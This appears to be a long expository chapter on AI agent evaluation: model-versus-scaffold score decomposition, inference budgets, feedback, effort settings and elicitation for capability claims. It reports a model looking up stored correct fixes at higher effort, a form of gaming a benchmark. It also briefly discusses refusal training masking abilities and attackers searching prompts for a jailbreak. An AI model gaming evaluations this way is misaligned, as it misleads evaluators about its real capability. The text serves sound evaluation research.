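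*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?* (2026) suggests that training in a plain coding loop has already adapted strong models to that loop. In its experiments, adding search trees or teams of workers helped little and often lowered scores. If this is right, elaborate scaffolds will matter less for strong models, but evaluators will still need to know which loop a model was trained in.

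Joint training also makes it harder to find a neutral scaffold. Even the minimal loop of SWE-bench's Bash Only ranking may favour models trained in a similar one. To compare products, an evaluator should test each model in the scaffold its customers will use. To support a claim about the weights, the evaluator should test the model in several scaffolds, including the one it was trained in, and report the scores separately before averaging them.

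## Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's

An evaluator who has run several models in several scaffolds may be able to split each score into a part due to the model and a part due to the scaffold. In evidence-centered design, this would be a competency model with two attributes, one belonging to the trained network and the other to the software around it.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, build such a competency model by extending the Rasch model. The ordinary Rasch model would give every pairing of a model and a scaffold its own ability θ. They make that ability a sum:

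P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task)

They fitted this formula to public results from four coding benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 got an ability of 2.61, and Terminus 2, a scaffold, got −0.49. The average task in GSO, a benchmark about making code run faster, has a difficulty of 2.91. For a task of that difficulty, the predicted chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds with Terminus 2 is σ(2.61 − 0.49 − 2.91) = σ(−0.79), or about 31%. With ForgeCode, a scaffold rated 0.77, the chance rises to σ(0.47), or about 62%.

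The two scaffolds are 1.26 units apart, so switching from the weaker to the stronger multiplies the odds of success by e^1.26, or about 3.5. The formula assumes the same multiplier for every model on every task, so the models should rank in the same order in every scaffold, apart from chance.

### What the data cannot determine

Suppose you add 5 to the ability of every model and subtract 5 from that of every scaffold. No prediction changes, because for any constant c

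(θ_model + c) + (θ_scaffold − c) = θ_model + θ_scaffold

The zero point is therefore a convention, but the data can determine differences, such as the 1.26 units between the two scaffolds or the 0.73 units between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5. Terminus 2's negative value does not mean that models do worse with it than with no scaffold, and 2.61 is not the ability of Claude Opus 4.5 on its own, because the scale has no point that represents "no scaffold". Testing the models with a single prompt and no tools would only add another condition with its own value.

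Even estimating the differences between models or between scaffolds requires testing some of them in more than one combination. If a company's model runs only in the company's scaffold, and no other model runs there, the results show only the sum of their contributions, so a total of 3 could be 2 from the model and 1 from the scaffold, or the reverse. If the model also runs in other scaffolds, you can subtract its ability to get a value for the company's scaffold, but that value will include anything that makes the scaffold suit this particular model. This problem is common in public data. Of the 72 scaffolds that Ge and colleagues rated, 46 appeared only once, and those that appeared once with a strong model tended to get high ratings.

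The same problem affects groups of models. If no shared scaffold connects two groups, either directly or through a chain of other model-scaffold pairings, the data cannot show which group is better. A Bayesian analysis will still produce an answer, because it relies on prior assumptions where data are missing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) warns that such assumptions are no substitute for the missing overlap.

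### Predicting new pairings

Ge and colleagues tested the formula on pairings of model and scaffold that were absent from the data used to fit it, although that data included each model and each scaffold separately. They scored its predictions by AUC, the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen successful run a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed run. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

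| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Sum of model and scaffold abilities | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Ceiling: one ability per pairing, fitted to all results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The sum closes most of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. But the baseline leaves out both the model and the scaffold, so the improvement over it does not show how much the scaffold contributes.

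These results also give little support for adding the abilities rather than combining them another way. In a separate test on SWE-bench Verified, the sum scored 0.939, while using only the larger of the two abilities or only the smaller scored 0.937. Using the larger assumes that the stronger part of an agent makes up for the weaker, while using the smaller assumes that the weaker part holds back the stronger. These two rules may predict about equally well because both can nearly ignore the scaffold, the first by giving it a very low ability and the second by giving it a very high one.

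Ge and colleagues also compared their model abilities with estimates from a single scaffold. The Terminal-Bench team ran every model in Terminus 2, and abilities estimated from those runs alone correlated at 0.974 with abilities from the full data. This is reassuring about the order of the models, but the full data averaged only 2.98 scaffolds per model, including Terminus 2, and Ge and colleagues caution that having so few may explain the high correlation. They also expect the formula to work less well as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

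Another of their experiments gives a better idea of the errors for particular pairings. They used the sum as a first guess at the ability of 30 new pairings on SWE-bench Verified. The guess was off by 0.79 on average, enough to turn a true 50% chance of success into a predicted 69% or 31%, and slightly more than the estimated gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Some of the error must come from imprecise estimates, but some may be interaction, where a scaffold suits some models better than others.

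AUC can be high despite such errors because a wrong ability estimate shifts the predictions for all of a pairing's tasks in the same direction. This doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect comparisons between two runs of the same pairing. In comparisons between pairings, the difference in task difficulty is often large enough to outweigh the error. The baseline, which used only task difficulty, reached an AUC of 0.852.

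### The Corral experiments

For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran more than 25,000 trials in Corral, their framework for testing scientific agents. They ran each of three models in the same two scaffolds, on tasks from eight scientific domains. The tasks included identifying ions in a solution and operating an atomic force microscope.

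In one analysis, the base model's reasoning ability, measured with a separate set of questions, accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, while the scaffold accounts for 1.5%. Including the model's knowledge raises its share to 45.2%. Most of the rest comes from the tasks.

The 1.5% is a fair result for these scaffolds, but the two are very similar. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as a single text, while in the other scaffold it makes its requests through a structured interface. Both offer the same tools, and neither adds a planner or a reviewer. The models, however, ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing three similar models in two very different scaffolds could have produced the opposite result.

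The analysis also could not have detected an interaction between model and scaffold, because none of the eight formulas that Ríos-García and colleagues compared includes such a term. There may have been an interaction. In their hand-labelled records, GPT-4o made fewer syntax errors with the structured interface than in ReAct (20 versus 100), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more (17 versus 8).

### Pairings that do not add up

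Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, once each. They measure interaction by comparing each pairing's score with what its two parts would lead you to expect:

expected score = model's average + scaffold's average − overall average

Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8 points across the scaffolds, and the Goose scaffold averaged 62.5 across the models. The overall average was 65.0, so if model and scaffold effects were additive, Qwen in Goose would have scored about 50.3, but it scored 25.9.

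Most of the other pairings were much closer to expectation. I calculate from the published scores that interaction and random variation, which a single run cannot separate, together account for about 38% of the variance among the 70 pairings, or 17% without Qwen. A formula that adds the model's and scaffold's contributions can therefore do well on most pairings and still be useless for a few.

Averages over several benchmarks can also hide interactions between model and scaffold. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) crossed models with four scaffolds, ran every task four times, and measured how often a run ended normally with something to grade. For Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI, this rate was 17.6 points below expectation on a set of SWE-bench problems and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench, a test of long-context planning. Averaged over six benchmarks, the deviation was only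 0.1 points. On ClawMark, which simulates several days of office work, switching from OpenCode to Codex CLI lowered Kimi's score from 70.4 to 12.0 but lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's by only 2.4 points.

Some differences of this kind are consistent with the formula. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also found that stronger models tend to gain less from advanced scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, and the formula predicts something similar. A scaffold that adds one unit of ability raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%.

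Reversals are harder to reconcile with the formula, which puts the models in the same order in every scaffold. Starace found reversals on GAIA, and *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer one. Out of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands scaffold and 19 in one called PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. On the scale of θ, Claude leads by 0.32 in OpenHands and trails by 1.26 in PI. That change is about three standard errors if the four scores are treated as independent. Li and colleagues ran each task once and picked out this contrast from many, so the true change is probably smaller, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

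They also found plausible causes in the records. PI's command line has no default time limit, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck on a final command that never finished. GPT usually set its own time limits. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them by Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit request with a required part missing. Faults like these affect only models with a particular habit, so a single score for scaffold quality cannot represent them.

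A scaffold effect that is significant for one model but not another does not by itself establish an interaction between model and scaffold. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of compliance with banking rules, the choice of scaffold had a significant effect on one model (p < 0.001) and no detectable effect on another (p = 0.92). The direct test of whether scaffold effects differed between the models gave p = 0.07, which the paper calls suggestive rather than conclusive.

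### A crossed design that could decide

To test the sum properly, an evaluator would run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, several times each, and fit the formula with an extra term for each pairing:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold + γ_pairing − β_task)

The γ values have to average zero across each model's scaffolds and across each scaffold's models, or they could absorb the model and scaffold abilities. If they are all close to zero, the simple sum is enough. Otherwise, the evaluator can estimate them on half of the tasks and check whether they improve predictions on the other half, and then on a different benchmark. If Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI passed the first check but failed the second, its γ would describe how the pairing does on one kind of task. A scaffold can also make particular tasks relatively easier, which is called differential item functioning and needs a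 further term. The evaluator should report the error for each pairing as well as the AUC.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) comes closest to this design. It tested five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Even with no real interaction, random variation between runs would add about 6 percentage points to the interaction's share, because averaging three runs doesn't remove all of that variation. The real interaction is therefore probably nearer 6% than 12%, much smaller than the model's share but perhaps half the size of the scaffold's.

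That figure is an average. The scaffold mattered most when the task was to search long patient histories, where the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variance. On this task and on clinical calculation, scaffolds differed mostly in how often a run ended with any answer. On questions that every scaffold answered, scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for eight of the ten combinations of model and task. An evaluator who records missing answers separately may find that much of a scaffold's effect has little to do with how well the model reasons.

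The design also needs enough scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues calculate reliability, the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. With unlimited tasks and n scaffolds, the most it can reach is

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / n)

If the two variances are equal, the limit on reliability is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.91 with ten, however many tasks the evaluator adds. The nine benchmarks in their main analysis had only two or three scaffolds each, and the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The lowest value was for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with two scaffolds, where they estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability only to 0.153. For ranking complete agents, where the interaction counts as part of what is measured, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994.

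## The model under a stated inference budget as the examinee

Even one model in one scaffold doesn't have a single score, because it may solve more problems if it can work for longer. Pimpale and colleagues' 33%, for instance, holds only under their caps on messages and tokens. An evaluator who counts such a limit as part of the examinee has to state it, and would naturally then vary it to see how the score changes.

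The result is a curve. For each run i, let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model has used when it first gives a correct answer. The score at a budget of t tokens is the share of the N runs that have succeeded by then:

S(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here 1(κᵢ ≤ t) is 1 if the run succeeded within t tokens and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model succeeds in three of five runs, after 200,000, 900,000 and 4 million tokens. Its score is 0% at 100,000 tokens, 40% at 1 million and 60% at 10 million.

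Scoring one set of long runs at earlier cutoffs gives the score at every smaller budget without separate runs. This assumes that a model given a small budget would work exactly as it did at the start of a long run. But a model told its limit might work differently, as a student who knows she has ten minutes will skip the hard questions.

### Speed tests and power tests

Educational testers distinguish between speed tests and power tests. Daniel Jurich's history of the subject, in Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020), credits Harold Gulliksen with formalising the distinction in 1950. A pure speed test has easy items and a strict time limit, so the score measures how many items a person can get through in that time. A pure power test has items of varying difficulty and no time limit, so the score measures how many the person can solve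 at all. Most real exams are a mixture, usually because unlimited time is impractical.

If the claim is that a support chatbot can answer within two seconds, speed is part of what the evaluator is measuring. But when the evaluator wants to know what mathematics a model can do, a tight inference budget adds an auxiliary demand, and the evaluator would like to loosen the budget until it no longer affects the result.

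The psychologist Louis Thurstone defined ability as the difficulty at which a person has an even chance of success "in infinite time". That definition works only if performance levels off as people take more time. Tijmstra and Bolsinova argue in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* (2018) that a test with an effective time limit measures ability at a certain speed. People lose different amounts of accuracy when they hurry, so their ranking can change with the speed the test demands.

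In a long AI run, every success by 1 million tokens also counts at 10 million. If two models come in the same order at both points, that is weaker evidence that the order holds across budgets than the same result from separate runs at each budget would be. An early study of timed tests had the same weakness. In 1923, as Jurich recounts, Ruch and Koerth gave 122 people an army intelligence test. The test-takers wrote in black pencil for the normal time, in blue for the same time again, and in red for as long as they liked. Scores at the first time limit correlated at 0.945 with the final scores, which fit early testers' view that extra time hardly changed the order. Davidson and Carroll objected in 1945 that the first score was part of the last, so the two were bound to agree.

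### Thirty million tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured such curves over an unusually wide range. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks in a single ReAct scaffold. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from May 2025 to March 2026. The token limit for each run was between 5 million and 30 million, depending on the benchmark, and the scaffold summarised the conversation when it grew too long.

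A model could also keep submitting new answers. A run ended when the tokens ran out or when another language model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent. In one of two feedback conditions, a run also ended once the model gave a fully correct answer. Every model had five runs per task in each condition.

The table shows the average gain beyond the largest budget that published evaluations typically use. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, log₁₀(extended/typical).

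| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
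| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is small mainly because its budget rose by only about a third. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores barely changed, even with over 600 times the usual budget.

Performance on SWE-Bench Pro was almost flat only from 16 million tokens, the top of its typical range. Some evaluations stop at roughly 473,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks from 1 to 10 million tokens.

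The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable. It is based on 12 problems, so each one accounts for more than 8 percentage points of the score, and the gain varied widely between models. The problems are also public, and some may be in newer models' training data.

How failed attempts ended can also show whether a limit matters. In 1971 Stafford proposed a speededness quotient, the share of a test's wrong or missing answers that come from questions candidates never reached. A quotient near 0 indicates mostly a power test, and one near 1 indicates mostly a speed test. A similar measure for AI is the share of unsuccessful runs that ran out of tokens. When models learned whether their answers were right, this share was 39% on Terminal-Bench, 14% on FrontierMath, 8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro.

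Stafford's quotient has a known flaw, because candidates who guess wildly in the last minute leave no blanks. The flaw in the AI version is that a figure of 1% shows that the budget didn't stop the model, but not that the model had done all it could. Most of the other failed runs ended because the model kept repeating itself, and a scaffold that pushed it towards a fresh approach might have made use of the remaining tokens.

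### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model may have a higher curve because it solves tasks that the older one never could, because it needs fewer tokens, or because it succeeds more often on tasks both can solve. McFadyen and colleagues separate these three causes. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens it needs to solve the tasks within its reach. *Reliability* is the share of runs in which it solves those tasks.

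They added earlier AISI results from 71 hacking puzzles, then estimated how each quantity changed from the oldest model to the newest. Reach grew on all six benchmarks. The chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 25 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 49 on the hacking puzzles. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on the hacking puzzles and about two thirds as many on Terminal-Bench, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. A model with more reach also solves harder tasks, which take more tokens, and this could distort the comparisons. When McFadyen and colleagues kept only the tasks that every model could solve, the results were similar on the four benchmarks where efficiency had improved.

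A fixed budget can understate what newer models can do, mainly because they can complete longer tasks. AISI finds that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones only the newest models could have solved.

Time horizons show the size of the effect most clearly. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's hacking puzzles, one recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so estimates of how fast AI is improving also depend on the budget.

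AISI says that newer models generally gain more from extra computation, but not all the benchmarks support this. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each curve rises once a model starts solving tasks, then correlated the models' rankings by steepness and by release date. The correlation was 0.94 for the hacking puzzles, 0.60 for FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

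A small budget can also overstate progress when a new model is more efficient. If it solves the same tasks as an old one with a quarter of the tokens, its lead is large under a tight cap and shrinks once both models have plenty of tokens. Whether a small budget understates or overstates progress depends on which improved more, the range of tasks the model can solve with ample tokens or its efficiency.

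### A model with a checker

McFadyen and colleagues ran every model under two feedback conditions. In one, they told the model after each submission whether its answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned). In the other, they told it only that its answer had been saved.

On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the score by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 without it. First answers scored about 24% in both conditions, so the final scores were roughly 50% and 33%. The model, scaffold and token limit were the same in both.

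The 50% is a score for a model plus a checker that has the answers. The model can submit its best guess and, if the checker rejects it, submit the next. Most of the gain came within the first 13 answers. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions because, with four options and a reliable checker, anyone can reach the right answer by the fourth try.

Even the 33% includes some outside help. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, although the model had no way of knowing which. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then spoiled it, and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro. Somebody who simply takes the model's last answer should therefore expect less than the curve indicates, and a curve of this kind can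 never fall, however much the model's final answers deteriorate. (In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best answer recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.)

Whether a test should include a checker depends on whether the claim assumes one is available. Someone breaking into a computer finds out immediately whether an attack worked, and a programmer can run the tests, so a score with feedback is fair evidence about both uses. A patient with a medical question has no checker. Feedback mattered less on the other benchmarks. Its effect was statistically significant on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, but not on the remaining three.

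The same issue arises when the evaluator spends a budget on several separate runs. With 5 million tokens, one long run solved 41.7% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions on average. Ten runs of 500,000 tokens solved 60.6% at least once, but a user would need a way to recognise the successful run. On FrontierMath, splitting 10 million tokens this way gained only 2.8 points on average, and three of the newest models did worse. A stated budget of 10 million tokens is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator also says how the model may divide it.

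### When two curves cross

Suppose model A scores 40% with 100,000 tokens and 45% with 10 million, while model B rises from 30% to 60% over the same range. If both curves are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and x is the number of tenfold increases above 100,000 tokens, then

A = 40 + 2.5x and B = 30 + 15x

The two models both score 42% when 10 = 12.5x, so x = 0.8, which is a budget of 100,000 × 10^0.8, or about 630,000 tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 300,000 tokens would correctly report that A is better, and one with a cap of 3 million would correctly report that B is, because the ranking depends on the budget.

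The ranking of two test-time strategies can reverse as the inference budget grows. *Interaction Scaling*, a 2026 study, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks using two strategies. With 1,000 tokens, making several independent attempts and keeping the best solved 80.0% of the tasks, while repeatedly revising one attempt in response to feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 77.8% and revision solved 93.3%. The task set is small, but the reversal is far larger than the variation between repeats, which was about 3 points.

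*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that all of them kept improving with more tokens, but that each tenfold increase eventually produced smaller gains. A straight line is therefore a convenient simplification, and extending it beyond the largest budget tested is likely to overestimate performance.

### Tokens, dollars and minutes

An evaluator who compares models at equal budgets also has to choose the budget's unit. Suppose model A costs $5 per million tokens and model B costs $20. With 2 million tokens each, B scores 49.5% and A scores 43.3%. With $10 each, A still gets 2 million tokens, but B gets only 500,000 and scores 40.5%, which puts A ahead. B doesn't catch up until the budget reaches about $17 per model.

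Token counts are the most stable unit, since a provider can change its prices without changing the model. But they add together tokens with very different prices. Much of an agent's total may be earlier conversation, which the scaffold resends at every step and the provider has already processed and stored. On the price list in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, 10 million input tokens cost $80 if they are new and $2 if they are read from storage. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of the benchmark CORE-Bench, also found that accuracy was related differently to token use than to cost.

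A budget in dollars is closer to what a buyer cares about, but the results go out of date quickly as prices change. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, so the same money buys 25% more tokens.

The time a model takes to finish a task depends on the provider's hardware as well as the model. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the standard price. With fast mode, the model can do up to 2.5 times as much work under a ten-minute limit, but only half as much under a ten-dollar limit. Terminal-Bench uses time limits, so a slow connection to the provider can lower a model's score.

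Readers often can't place a published score on any of these scales. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including papers, model reports and leaderboards, for the seven benchmarks they analysed. Of the 61 sources, 42 gave no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no cost limit.

### Effort settings

Many recent results come with a named effort level instead of a budget. Anthropic's current models have five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's documentation for the setting, *Effort*, calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The level influences how much the model thinks and how many tools it calls, but the model still determines how many tokens it uses on each task.

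Effort level names are also specific to each model. Anthropic warns that a given level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 5. Defaults differ too, so an evaluator who leaves the setting out gets high effort on Claude Opus 5 and medium on Opus 5.5, and could wrongly attribute all of the difference in results to the models.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compared the three best models it tested at "high", the highest setting all three offered. They ranked in the same order as at their best settings and scored within a point of each other. This is a sensible check, but the three companies' "high" settings may use very different amounts of computation.

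Raising a model's effort level can increase its cost without solving more tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at several levels each. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed. This is poor evidence that the extra effort did harm, because the study ran each task only once per level, and a smaller experiment with four runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money either. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

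Sun and colleagues also found that scores can rise with effort partly because the model looks up the answers more often. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, a project's stored history can include the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its xhigh score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. An evaluator therefore has to read the records to tell whether a higher score at higher effort comes from more searching for existing fixes.

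Effort levels can be hard to compare, as in Anthropic's November 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents do real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The table lists Fable's score as "High effort", two levels below its maximum, while the other models ran at their highest available settings.

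Fable 5.2's lead might have been even larger at max effort, but more effort does not always help. According to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5, that model did best on the benchmark Vending-Bench at high effort, not max. The table supports the claim that Fable 5.2 at high effort did about twice as well as the other two at their highest settings. But it gives no token counts or costs, and a company with a fixed amount to spend per project would still need to know what each attempt cost.

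## Elicitation and claims about what a model can or cannot do

People may say that GPT-4 can pass the bar exam and not mention a prompt, a scaffold or an inference budget. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, ask what would make such a claim true. They take the model to be its weights and architecture, and treat prompts, decoding settings and scaffolds as background conditions, like the lighting when someone inspects a vase. They accept that this division is largely a convention, and that a complex enough scaffold may create a new model.

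On a simple view, a model can do X if it reliably succeeds at X under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most machine-learning practitioners work with this idea, but they think it wrongly counts coincidental successes as abilities. For example, someone might correctly separate Ming vases from forgeries only because they have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or because the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Similarly, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

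One account of what a model can do adapts the conditional analysis, an old idea from philosophy that a person can do something if she would do it when she tried. On this account, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to.

### What stands in for trying

Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They don't assume that models have intentions. To test whether a model is trying to do X, the evaluator changes the input in ways that should matter and in ways that shouldn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but changing "+" to "plus" should not. A model following an instruction to output 57 gives the same answer when the numbers change. One following an instruction to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may give a different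 answer when only the wording changes.

The evaluator runs many questions under several conditions, discards the outputs that are not attempts, and calculates the success rate among the rest. Suppose a model refuses 700 of 1,000 chemistry questions, attempts the other 300 and gets 270 right. It scores 27% overall but 90% on the questions it attempts. On this account, training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes attempts rarer without removing the ability. Worked examples in a prompt can make attempts more common, while written reasoning makes them more successful.

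The 90% figure may be too high, because the 300 questions the model attempted could be the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

Their test can also discard wrong answers from a model that is attempting the task. For example, a model might answer 60% of sums correctly, independently for each wording, and never give the same wrong answer to two wordings of a sum. Its answers to two wordings would then agree 36% of the time, and would always be correct when they agreed. An evaluator who kept only those answers would report a 100% success rate for a model that is wrong 40% of the time. It would be safer to use a separate sample of questions to decide whether the model is attempting the task at all under a given prompt, and then count every answer it gives under that prompt.

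Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way of detecting attempts. They note that it doesn't suit tasks like translation, where almost any change to the input changes the right answer, and that evaluators may sometimes have to examine the model's internal processing instead.

### Objections from the philosophy of ability

Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised a well-known problem for the conditional analysis in the 1960s. A person may be unable to try something even though she would succeed if she tried. The equivalent for AI is a model whose safety training is so effective that no prompt gets it to attempt hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can produce hate speech.

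Harding and Sharadin reply that they could adopt an amendment by Mandelkern and colleagues. On the amended view, someone can do X if some action is available to her that would result in X if she tried it. The amendment also handles the case of a dancer who flails whenever she tries to dance but dances well when she is trying to do something else. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin measure an action's availability by the probability that the model produces text that counts as doing it. The perfectly trained model has no available action that would result in hate speech, so it lacks the ability to produce it.

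The amendment makes ability a matter of degree, so anyone who claims that a model has an ability should state how many attempts the model is allowed. The number of attempts matters in the dispute over reinforcement learning, for example.

Another difficulty is what philosophers call masking. Suppose a chatbot's content filter blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, although the model and filter together lack it. Similarly, a person can break vases in general but not one wrapped in thick padding. An evaluator could therefore correctly report that the chatbot cannot give instructions for making a weapon but that its weights can.

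### One success or every failure

An ability claim needs only one method of elicitation that works, while an inability claim needs every permitted method to fail. Let E be the set of permitted methods and S(e) the model's true success rate with method e. Then the most that the model can do under E is

C(E) = max S(e), over all e in E

A single method with S(e) ≥ t proves that the model can reach a threshold t. To claim that the model cannot reach t, S(e) must be below t for every e in E. Adding methods to E can raise C(E) but never lower it, so it can overturn a claim that the model cannot reach t, but not a claim that it can.

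For example, suppose the threshold t is 60% on the four theory-of-mind tests that Qian and colleagues used. If E contains only the plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini cannot reach t, because it scored 48.8%. If E also includes scaffolds that the model wrote for itself, it can reach t, because its scores with those scaffolds averaged 70.6% in one coding environment. E can also include fine-tuning on a stated number of examples and larger inference budgets. The claim "GPT-5.4-mini cannot score 60%" is therefore incomplete until someone states what E contains.

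E is often too large to test in full, for example when it contains every prompt a user might type. Suppose an evaluator draws 50 prompts at random from those that users write, and all of them fail. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such prompts work. This is reassuring about ordinary users, who mostly ask once or twice, but much less so about an attacker. If 1% of prompts work, 50 random prompts will all fail about 60% of the time, but an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding one that works.

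### METR's elicitation guidelines

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines for dealing with elicitation methods that an evaluator has no time to try. The guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of it.

The evaluator begins with basic elicitation. This includes fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, if it doesn't already, and giving it a command line, room to reason and a way to manage long tasks. If the model or scaffold has several versions, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.

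Next, the evaluator runs the agent on a set of development tasks, reads the records of its failures and sorts them into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The agent code may have cut off the instructions, for instance, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
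- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one kind of task that may do harm on others. An agent that checks every step, for example, may run out of tokens on long tasks and avoid mistakes on short ones.

The evaluator fixes the spurious failures and makes a good-faith effort on the rest. The evaluator stops after dealing with every major type of failure, or after dealing with the top five and finding that new types are emerging.

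The agent attempts the separate test tasks only after this. Real failures on these tasks count as failures. For a spurious failure, the evaluator may fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. These options can give different scores. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 test tasks, with 20 spurious failures and 30 real ones. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives 70%, but if the agent solves 12 of the 20 on a rerun, the score is 62%. The 70% figure is sensible for a claim of inability, because it assumes the best outcome on every task that failed for a trivial reason, but it would be far too generous as evidence of ability.

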